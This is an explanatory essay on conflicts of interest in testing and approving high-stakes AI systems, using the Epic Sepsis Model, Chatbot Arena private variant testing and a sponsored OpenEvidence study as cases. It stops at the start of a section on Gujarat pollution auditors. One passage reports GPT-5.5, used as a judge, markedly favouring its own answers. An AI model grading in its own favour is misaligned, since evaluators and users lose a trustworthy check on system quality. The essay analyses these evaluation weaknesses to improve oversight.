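# Conflicts of interest in evaluating and approving AI systems for high-stakes uses

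## What is a conflict of interest, and who has one when an AI system is approved?

A conflict of interest arises when a person responsible for judging something also stands to gain or lose from the verdict. A judge who owns shares in a defendant's company has a conflict of interest, as does a doctor who takes fees from a drug's maker and then decides whether to prescribe the drug. Before a hospital uses an AI system to monitor patients, an employer uses one to screen applicants, or a company releases a powerful general-purpose model, somebody tests the system and somebody permits or buys it. Many of these people have a stake in the decision. These uses are high-stakes because a wrong decision can kill or injure people, cost them their liberty or livelihood, or do harm on a large scale.

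### Primary and secondary interests

The terms used to describe conflicts of interest come from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, Thompson (1993) distinguished a primary interest from secondary ones. The primary interest is what the judgment should serve, such as the welfare of patients or the truth of a research finding. A secondary interest is anything else the person making the judgment might gain, such as money or promotion for a scientist. There is usually nothing wrong with wanting these things, but they become a problem when they influence a decision that should depend on the primary interest.

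A committee of the US Institute of Medicine took up this account in 2009. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, it defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or action. Thompson had written of conditions under which judgment tends to be influenced in this way. The committee wrote of a risk instead, and explicitly concluded that a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it.

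A conflict of interest does not always distort a finding, so it is a mistake to infer from a conflict alone that a particular finding is false. In *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2026) examined 178 trials in hand surgery. Authors had declared a conflict in 36.8% of the trials with a favourable main result and 34.5% of those with an unfavourable one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The sample could easily hide a real effect, since industry had funded only 32 of the trials, and Guimarães and colleagues cite research that did find one in other fields of surgery.

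People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that others should judge their motives or the quality of their work rather than their finances. The National Academies committee answered that nobody can reliably infer motives from a long run of small decisions, and that trying to would be slow and intrusive. It added that most people who depend on the work cannot check it, and those who can may get to it only after the damage is done. Checking the work is especially hard with AI, because outsiders mostly see what the developer chooses to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that this material rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result.

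Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee assessed by asking how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood grows with the size of the gain, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much the person judging can decide alone. The harm grows with the number of people affected and shrinks when someone independent reviews the decision. Even small payments can matter. A tester who takes modest payments from one company for ten years, and who alone decides what counts as a failure, probably has a worse conflict than one who gave the company a single well-paid talk and then applied a fixed protocol.

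### What a conflict of interest is not

Suppose a company has built an alarm that reads hospital records and warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, the body's extreme and sometimes fatal reaction to an infection. The alarm and all the figures about it below are hypothetical. An outside laboratory tests the alarm and wrongly reports that it works.

A laboratory that tests a company's sepsis alarm and hopes for next year's contract has a conflict of interest, even if its report is entirely correct. Error, incompetence, ordinary bias and fraud are different problems, and each can occur without a conflict of interest. A statistician who counts forty patients twice makes an error, which could as easily hurt the company as help it. A laboratory is incompetent if it passes the alarm for a newborn ward, where the alarm fails, because nobody on staff knew that sepsis looks different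 in newborns. A tester who trained in intensive care and measures every patient against the very sick ones is biased, but gains nothing from it. Someone who deletes the patients the alarm missed commits fraud.

Fraud and conflicts of interest can occur together, which is one reason people confuse them. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, opens with the case of Phar-Mor, an American drugstore chain that overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years without its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, noticing. Phar-Mor's inflated inventories were fraud. The auditors had a conflict of interest because they depended on a client whose books they were supposed to doubt, and they would have had it even if the books had been accurate. A federal jury later found the auditors liable on fraud charges too. Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to apply before there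 is any wrongdoing to prove. Once a secondary interest has distorted a judgment, in the view of the National Academies committee, the matter becomes a different offence, such as misconduct or malpractice, with different procedures.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator, as an institution, comes to serve the industry it oversees. A captured regulator might design its tests for AI sepsis tools so that manufacturers can pass them comfortably, even if no individual official has a financial stake. Industry can also pressure a regulator without capturing it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) recounts how the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in 2000 to bar auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audited. The large accounting firms lobbied hard and increased their donations to the political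 parties, members of Congress pressured the commission, and it settled for a rule that let the consulting continue as long as companies disclosed the fees. The commission was probably not captured, because a captured regulator would be unlikely to propose such a ban.

An official deciding whether to approve the sepsis alarm owes patients both protection from a bad device and quick access to a good one. These duties can conflict, and the committee would call that a conflict of obligation because both are primary interests. The official would have a conflict of interest if they hoped for a job with the manufacturer.

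### What an evaluator or approver can gain

Most rules focus on money. The committee thought money was easier to count than other rewards, and therefore easier to regulate fairly, but not more corrupting.

Access to a model can influence an evaluator as much as a fee can. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) brings together work reporting that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe too hard risk losing access or receiving legal threats. A contract that pays the same whatever the result therefore does not remove the conflict, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on a favorable report.

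Career prospects can give individuals a conflict of interest even when their employer is not at risk. A big accounting firm can survive the loss of any one client, but the career of the partner who runs that client's account may suffer. Moore and colleagues add that auditors at all levels frequently take jobs with the companies they audit. Institutions can also have a conflict of interest because of prestige. For example, a university hospital that helped invent the sepsis alarm has a reputational stake in its success, whether or not the hospital earns royalties.

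Political loyalty can also create a conflict of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, observes that government testers have strong reason to look for an AI model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but no comparable reason to look for one that favours the executive branch, because they work for it.

Ideological commitment means a conviction about AI that an evaluator brings to the test. It can bias the evaluator against approval as easily as towards it. Someone who has spent years warning that a technology is dangerous may be reluctant to report that a particular version is safe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators and developers may think too much alike. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with the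 developers' own staff. The two groups share friends, professional circles and ideas about which risks are real, so the result may be a "monoculture" in which nobody thinks to ask certain questions.

Kalkar and colleagues consider political and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and leave the remedy to further research. A rule can require shareholders to declare their holdings, sell them or step aside, but people cannot sell their convictions, and may mistake them for knowledge of the subject rather than see them as interests. Recusal, the withdrawal of a conflicted person from a judgment, does not help much either, because excluding everyone with firm views on AI would leave few people who have thought about it. Somebody would also have to decide which views disqualify an evaluator, and political groups would want that power. Kalkar and colleagues therefore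 allow evaluators to have values, provided that those values do not settle the finding in advance.

### Bias without dishonesty

Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is probably the exception among professionals with conflicts of interest. Their theory of "moral seduction" is that most professionals do not notice the pressures building up on them. Auditing researchers had long roughly assumed that an auditor either does an honest job or chooses to collude.

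A conflict of interest first affects how people read the evidence. People with a stake in a conclusion dwell on the facts that support it and question the inconvenient ones harder. Suppose 100 patients in the test of the sepsis alarm develop sepsis. The alarm sounds for 80 of them, but for 30 of those 80 it sounds only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. A tester could reasonably report that the alarm caught 80% of the cases, since a late alarm still confirms the diagnosis, or 50%, since a late alarm tells the doctor nothing new. A tester who wants the contract renewed will tend to sincerely believe that 80% is the more sensible figure.

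An auditor who is lenient one year finds it harder to be strict the next. Moore and colleagues describe how this happens in accounting. In the first year, the auditor accepts a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly past that edge, and objecting would now expose the previous year's leniency. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are hiding the violation together. At each step, objecting would immediately lose the auditor income and goodwill, while going along carries only some chance of disgrace later. People who must choose between a certain loss and a gamble on a worse one often take the gamble.

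The professionals in all these cases feel immune to such influence. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' professional body, told the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." On this theory, Shamis may have been sincere, so such assurances are weak evidence that a professional is unbiased. The commissioners were looking for a memo that would prove corrupt intent, but people without corrupt intent would have had no reason to write one.

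A theory that predicts the absence of evidence is hard to refute in any single case, so support for it has to come from comparing groups, and some does. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared what people said publicly with what they judged privately when they had clear incentives to be objective. Affiliation with an interested party shifted both in the same direction. If the participants had only been saying what suited their side, their private answers should have moved back towards the truth. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* provides weaker support. It put a hypothetical case to eighty experienced auditors from international firms and found a reluctance to issue warnings, which it classed as unintentional. But the auditors feared that a warning would cause a struggling client to fail, and they could have been conscious of that fear.

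These were studies of accounting and of judgment in general. Kalkar and colleagues treat how far the same bias affects AI evaluators as an open research question. The size of the effect in real audits is also disputed. But AI testing leaves a great deal to the tester's discretion, which makes it easier to interpret results in a self-serving way.

### From the developer to the bedside

Typically, a developer builds a high-stakes AI system, and an evaluator tests the system or its safeguards and reports the results. An approver (a regulator or certification body) then allows its sale or use. Finally, a buyer chooses the system and users work with it, though some systems skip one of these steps.

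Specialists classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer tests its own product. In a second-party assessment, a customer tests what a supplier offers. A third-party assessor neither makes the system nor has a customer's interest in it. Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's internal audit department independent enough, however separate it is from the product teams. The history of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, supports their view. Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to the highest standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on the Enron account.

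A third-party assessor can still have a conflict of interest. A laboratory that the developer picks and pays, for example, wants the developer's next contract. Many audits also have no outside assessor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of how AI systems fit together, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that more than 66% were only concepts or proposals.

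Here is how the sepsis alarm might travel.

At the company, the head of product decides whether the alarm is ready and which figures to show. Approving it brings sales and perhaps a bonus, and there is plenty of room in the choice of figures. A common one is the AUROC, the probability that the alarm gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) explains that this number averages over all patients and does not measure what any one of them gains or loses. An alarm can rank patients very well and still save nobody if it sounds too late. The harm falls on patients, and also on the nurses who answer the false alarms.

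The laboratory's lead statistician decides whether the 30 late alarms count as successes. Counting them as successes keeps the client happy and the data coming. If that decision is wrong, it harms people in hospitals that the statistician will never visit.

At the regulator, a reviewer decides whether the evidence is good enough. Approving the alarm closes the file, avoids an appeal by the company, and doesn't hurt the reviewer's chances of a job in industry. But if the approval is a mistake, it puts patients at risk in every hospital that buys the alarm. Wrongly rejecting a good alarm would also harm the patients it would have saved, though they would never know the rejection was the cause.

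At the hospital, the chief information officer decides to buy the system and may gain a promised saving or a reputation for being modern. A mistake again harms patients, along with staff who did not choose the product. Finally, a nurse decides whether to believe the alarm about a particular patient. Going along with the system saves the nurse time and is easy to defend afterwards. If the nurse trusts it and it is wrong, the patient gets unnecessary drugs after a false alarm, or goes without needed ones when no alarm sounds.

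The patient bears the worst of the harm at every step and makes none of the decisions. The company and the hospital may also be harmed later, through lawsuits or lost reputation.

People are readier to endorse a biased proposal that someone else has made than to make one themselves, according to research that Moore and colleagues cite. This makes the sequence look weaker than you would expect from the number of checks. After the head of product, nearly everyone in the story is accepting or rejecting someone else's proposal, and each can point to the previous person's approval. The National Academies committee did say that independent review makes a conflict less serious, but added that the reviewers must be effective and have no conflicts of their own.

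### The case for people with ties

Excluding everyone with a tie from the decision might leave nobody competent to make it. People with vested interests often know the subject best, an argument that Moore and colleagues set out before disputing how far it goes. The overlap is extreme in AI, where most expertise in the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, is found inside the companies that build them, as an article in Fortune (2026) observed while arguing for outside verification. Many of these experts hold shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues fear that barring all such shareholders from auditing would leave too few qualified auditors, and note that former employees of a private company cannot easily sell their shares at short notice.

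Medicine sometimes allows researchers with a conflict of interest to take part in a study when their expertise is needed. The National Academies committee gave the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery and helps design an early trial of it, because the hospital might not be able to administer the product safely without that scientist. The committee wanted such cases to be exceptional, and only after the risk had been reduced to an acceptable level.

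The argument from expertise is a good one, but it justifies less than people with ties tend to claim. The patent holder's knowledge is a reason to include them in the discussion, but not to let them count the results. The accounting firms made a similar argument when they said that consulting for a client made them better auditors of that client.

The disagreement is about which ties should disqualify an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the audited company but let other members of the team keep theirs if they disclose them. They would also let recent employees of the company do narrow technical jobs under someone else's lead. Kalkar and colleagues favour recusal for anyone who holds such shares personally or through immediate family. Which rule is better depends a good deal on how many competent people remain once shareholders are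 excluded. That number will change as more evaluators train outside the companies, so an exception made because evaluators are scarce should lapse once there are enough of them.

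## Do developers' own tests and sponsored studies favour their systems?

Studies that a manufacturer runs or pays for favour its product more often than other studies do. The evidence is fairly good for drugs and medical devices in general, but thin for medical AI. This difference can arise without anyone falsifying anything. A developer must decide whom to test the system on, what to compare it with, what counts as success, when to raise an alarm, when to stop testing and which results to publish. Most of these decisions have more than one reasonable answer, and the developer often knows in advance which answer suits the product. In the story of the sepsis alarm, the company's head of product makes the first such decision by choosing which figures to show.

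### Getting a good result without cheating

A maker who wanted the sepsis alarm to look good could start with the choice of patients. Sepsis that patients already have when they arrive at the hospital is usually easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward, so a test in emergency departments will tend to give better figures than a test across the whole hospital.

The company could also compare the alarm with a crude checklist instead of an experienced nurse or a rival's alarm. Comparisons with rivals are rare. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, found 131 studies of approved AI products that read eye images, and only ten compared two or more products.

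The company also chooses which outcome to measure. It could measure how well the alarm ranks patients, which takes weeks, or whether fewer patients die, which takes years. Researchers were tempted to choose quicker measures long before AI. Khan and colleagues cite research on diabetes trials, which found that only 18% of the trials studied had a main outcome that patients care about, such as strokes or loss of sight. Laboratory measurements are quicker and cheaper to collect, so a researcher can prefer them without wanting to make the product look good.

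A sepsis alarm gives every patient a score and sounds when the score passes a threshold. With a low threshold, it might catch 80 of 100 patients with sepsis and raise false alarms for 900 others, while with a high threshold it might catch 50 and raise false alarms for 200. If the company advertises only that the alarm catches 80% of cases, the claim can be true, but a hospital won't know from it how many false alarms to expect.

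Stopping early is harder to spot, because the published report may look the same as one from a study that tested its data only once. Suppose the alarm is no better than the checklist. A single test at the usual 5% significance level has about a one in twenty chance of falsely finding a difference. If the tester checks the data five times and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about one in seven.

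Finally, a company that tries the alarm in five hospitals can publish the results from the best two.

Developers have a further advantage when they operate the system themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of AI for fungal skin infections, points out that a test measures a tool's performance at its "expert-user ceiling" when its developers prepare the specimens and interpret the output. Ordinary clinicians who then use the tool make errors that the developers avoided because they knew it well.

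Tests of general-purpose models also leave room for choices that affect the results. Customers often use a model through a hosting company's servers, and in *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) found that one model scored 77.38 on a set of office tasks through one arrangement and 82.54 through another. The arrangements also differed in the testing software, and the real gap could be anything from almost nothing to about ten points. Leaving failed responses out of the total changed the systems' ranking. The three researchers, who work for the software company Iterate.ai, withheld the name of one hosting company because its terms prohibit benchmarking, a restriction that can keep bad results from being published.

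### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known dispute over a developer's figures in medical AI concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software used in many American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Across its own documents and data it had reported with some health systems, Epic put the model's AUROC at 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

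Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The AUROC was 0.63. At Michigan's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It also rarely compensated for late treatment, since only 183 of the patients with sepsis, or 7%, both triggered an alert and did not get antibiotics in time.

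Most alerts from Epic's sepsis model were false, and staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In the same article Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why Epic's figures differed so much from the Michigan team's. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could be credited with detecting sepsis that a doctor had already noticed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in.

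Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not much use to a hospital, but did not think the analysis was wrong. The definition raises the same question as whether to count the 30 late alarms in the hypothetical test. Epic chose a reasonable answer, which also raised the score.

In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic objected that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. It added that Michigan's threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. It also denied keeping the model secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula.

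The point about tuning is somewhat persuasive. The point about the threshold is less so, because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, so no choice of setting would have changed the 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than 67% of the cases. Letting customers inspect the formula is better than nothing, but Wong, Otles and colleagues had complained that the performance documents were confidential and had not been peer reviewed.

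Michigan was only one health system, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best figure.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, its developers trained it on Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital system can retrain it on its own patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, a figure its staff gave to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in a Microsoft Teams meeting. For *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, these researchers tested the new version on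 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found values from 0.82 to 0.92. This time the results supported Epic's figures, and in two of the four systems the model did better than Epic had claimed. The new version also did better than the old one at every site.

The improved model still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours.

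Wong, Currey and colleagues also followed Epic's recommendation to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The exclusion is fair if the question is how well the model works on patients it can score reliably, but a hospital would probably also want to know how many of all its sepsis patients the alarm will catch. Counting the excluded patients at Michigan as missed lowers the 60% to about 42%.

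By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Publishing the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. Visitors ask a question and choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical method turns the votes into scores. Companies advertise their positions on it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests and reported that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants of their models. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, plus 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The public saw scores only for models that the companies later released.

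A company gains from choosing the best-scoring of several variants even if all of them are equally good. Suppose it submits ten, and chance in the voting moves each score up or down, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, so that about two-thirds of the scores land within 8 points of the true level. Each score then has a 93.3% chance of landing less than 12 points above its true level. The chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about half, so the best score has an even chance of being at least 12 points too high. On average it is 12.3 points too high, and this would rise to about 16 points with 27 variants and 18 with 50.

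Singh and colleagues tried something similar on the real site, submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

The operator, LMArena, disputed much of the paper. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it pointed out that the margins of error of the two copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. This is correct, since two identical copies with margins of roughly 20 points either way would typically differ by about 11 points. But a company that publishes only its best score takes advantage of this noise, so the reply does little to answer the complaint.

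LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimate in one passage that privately testing ten variants gains a developer around 100 points, and in another that testing 20 gains around 50. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. By the arithmetic above, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points rather than 8. An 11-point advantage is small, but it could move a model up a few places on a crowded leaderboard.

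The advantage also fades as people vote on the released model. If the site pools old and new votes, a model that gained 12 points by luck in its first 3,000 votes keeps about 6 of them after 3,000 more, and about 1 after 33,000 more. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena therefore promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. It also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best model, which is true when the variants really differ in quality. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies did not address the unpublished scores, which would have helped outsiders judge how well each company was doing.

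Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena was defending its own product, and it noted that Cohere had tested nine models privately in 2025. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the basic mechanism without trusting either side.

Medical tests rarely have a steady supply of new data to correct inflated scores. If a company tries ten versions of an alarm on the same thousand patients and publishes the best score, the full boost from picking the best remains until somebody tests the alarm on new patients. This will explain some of the lower scores when outsiders test a product, even if the developer never thought of it as selecting results.

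### What sponsorship does to medical studies

The largest body of evidence comes from drugs and medical devices. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often.

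Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that these checks could not explain the gap. This makes sense if companies get their advantage from the choices described above, since a study can assign patients at random and still compare the new drug with a weak alternative.

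The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had too little evidence to tell whether sponsorship made a difference to findings on side effects. Their search ended in 2015, so the review offers no direct evidence about modern AI. Companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to succeed, which would produce some of the gap even if the trials were unbiased.

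More recent studies of trials have mostly had similar results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Favourable trials may attract more citations, though, which would inflate both figures. Guimarães and colleagues found a positive main result in 46.9% of the industry-funded hand-surgery trials they examined and 37.3% of the unfunded ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

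Researchers can also have a personal financial stake in the result. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examined 509 randomized trials from three leading medical journals. In 81 of them, at least one author declared shares in the company that funded the trial, and 75% of those trials favoured the treatment, compared with 38% of trials with non-profit funding. After adjustment for other ties and the source of funding, the odds of a favourable result were 3.53 times as high when an author held shares, with a plausible range of 1.59 to 7.86. Neither the other ties nor the source of funding had a clear effect after the adjustment.

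The effect of holding shares is hard to separate from the effects of commercial funding and employment. Of the 81 trials with shareholding authors, 74 had purely commercial funding, and company employees often hold shares. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado advise caution for this reason. People may also be more inclined to hold shares in companies whose products work. Still, shares differ from a consulting fee because a favourable trial result can raise their price.

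### Sponsored and independent tests of medical AI

Few studies make the same comparison for medical AI, and their results are mixed. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a meta-analysis, compares industry-funded studies of fracture detection software with other studies. The software caught 94% of fractures in the four industry-funded studies and 89% in 11 others. It correctly cleared 86% of patients without a fracture in the industry-funded studies and 90% in the others. The margins of error overlap on both measures. A slightly lower alert threshold in the industry-funded studies would produce the same pattern with no difference in quality, so this is close to a null result.

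Reviews of single fields give less precise hints. According to *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, independent researchers produced about 86% of the evidence on four leading stroke products. For newer uses, such as finding blockages in medium-sized brain arteries, the most favourable claims often came from manufacturers, while independent comparisons found the products roughly equal. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a November 2026 review of AI that analyses heart arteries, reports that a developer-led economic model found one kind of analysis highly cost-effective, while an independent assessment found too little evidence to build such a model.

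These examples are suggestive, but a reviewer can always find a few flattering company studies. A better test would compare developers' studies with independent ones across many products, under similar conditions. Most products have too little published evidence for that comparison. In the survey of eye-imaging AI by Ong and colleagues, manufacturers had funded or co-written 81 of the 131 studies, and seven of the 36 approved products had no published evidence on their performance.

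### The OpenEvidence comparison

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) went further than most studies to limit a developer's influence. It compared OpenEvidence, a specialised AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, with three general-purpose models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Doctors saw pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty and judged which was better. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points, while each of the other three lost at least as often as it won. OpenEvidence's margin was larger on the other four measures, reaching 38.8 points for the quality of sources.

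OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, carried it out and paid the doctors who took part. The authors had no affiliation with the company. Three of them fixed the statistical plan in advance, and one of those three did all the analysis. Neither the analyst nor the doctors knew which system was which, and the doctors saw the answers in random order with identical formatting. The authors published the questions, answers, ratings and code.

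These safeguards address several of the problems described earlier. Once the plan was fixed, nobody could choose the most flattering analysis after seeing which system had won. Doctors could not simply vote for a familiar brand, and outsiders can recalculate everything. But the safeguards apply mainly after the data exist, and OpenEvidence was involved in most of the earlier steps.

The main set of questions came from OpenEvidence's own users. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may ask a specialised tool the sort of question it handles well. They checked for this with HealthBench, a set of medical questions published by OpenAI, the maker of GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence still came first, but its lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points, so the check supports the ranking more than the size of the lead.

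The choice of graders may also have biased the results. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders preferred its answers on accuracy by 33.8 points and other doctors by 22.6, so familiarity may have influenced the ratings even though the names were hidden. The lead also grew when doctors could see the citations, perhaps because the citations were good or because they revealed which product had written the answer.

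The comparison was also somewhat uneven. OpenEvidence had built its product for this job, while the general-purpose models received the questions with little special instruction. Feng and colleagues say the comparison shows what a doctor would get from the ordinary product, not the best each model could do. That makes it useful to a hospital choosing between ready-made tools, but a less reliable guide for one that could afford to customise a general model. Feng and colleagues do not say whether OpenEvidence could have stopped publication if it had lost.

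Replacing the doctors with AI judges would have created a different conflict. When the researchers had the three general-purpose models grade the same pairs of answers, GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own. However, the AI judges generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, which modestly supports the result.

Another team's study, published in Nature Medicine the same month, found the opposite result, with general-purpose models beating specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several measures. Its questions came from users of an organisation's own version of ChatGPT, and 12 doctors from a single institution scored each answer separately against fixed criteria. In each study, the type of tool that did better was the one whose users had supplied the questions, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure that this was the reason. Running each study's method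 on the other's questions would help check this, but the other team had not yet released its questions when Feng and colleagues wrote.

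## What happens when the developer chooses and pays the evaluator?

A developer can answer doubts about its own tests by hiring somebody else to run them. In the developer-pays model, the developer selects the evaluator, agrees with it on what to examine and pays for the work. People in finance call this arrangement issuer-pays, because the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. The report can still favour the developer, because the developer hired several evaluators and kept the most favourable verdict or because the evaluator wanted another contract.

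### Shopping for a pass

Suppose a company hires three honest evaluators to test a defective sepsis alarm, and each has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With five evaluators, the chance rises to 67%. If one evaluator passes the alarm and the company's contracts let it discard the failing reports, hospitals will see only a favourable report from a reputable laboratory.

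A pass is less informative when the developer can choose the evaluator, because a product that fails with one evaluator may pass with another. Suppose 20 of every 100 alarms on the market are defective, and each evaluator passes all sound alarms and, independently of the others, one in five defective ones. If each alarm goes to one evaluator, 4 defective alarms pass along with the 80 sound ones, so about one approved alarm in 21 is defective. If every maker can try three evaluators and needs only one pass, nearly 10 defective alarms pass, or about one approved alarm in nine.

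Three evaluators who use the same test on similar patients will tend to make the same mistakes, so the company gains less from trying more than one. But a company that knows which evaluators are lenient doesn't need to try several. If the three pass defective alarms 5%, 20% and 35% of the time, it can hire only the third and will have no failing reports from the other two to hide.

### The value of the next contract

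Repeat business gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient even if the developer never shops around. Leniency is profitable when the future profit that an adverse report would cost the evaluator is greater than the penalty for detected leniency multiplied by the chance of detection.

Suppose a laboratory makes a profit of $200,000 a year from the alarm's maker and expects five more years of work. An adverse report would end the relationship, so F is $1 million. If somebody later shows that the laboratory was lenient, fines, damages and lost clients will cost it $4 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of leniency is $400,000, so the laboratory gains $600,000 on average by being lenient. At 25%, the expected cost equals F. At 30%, the expected cost is $1.2 million, so an honest report is more profitable.

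A larger penalty could have the same effect, but only if the laboratory can pay it. A small laboratory with only $2 million can't lose $4 million, so deterring it would take a 50% chance of detection. The remaining option is to reduce F. If somebody other than the developer decides who gets next year's work, an adverse report costs the laboratory nothing, and even a small chance of detection gives it a reason to report honestly.

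Flawed evaluations of AI systems are probably rarely detected. Somebody has to notice that a system works badly in use, trace the problem to the original test, and show that a competent evaluator would have caught it. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model needed tens of thousands of hospital records for the first step alone.

The formula also assumes that evaluators know when they are being lenient. If Moore and colleagues are right that most don't, penalties will deter less than the formula predicts, because people who believe they are being fair don't expect to be caught. Reducing F should work whether or not evaluators know they are being lenient.

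### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a rare experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid auditors and measured what happened.

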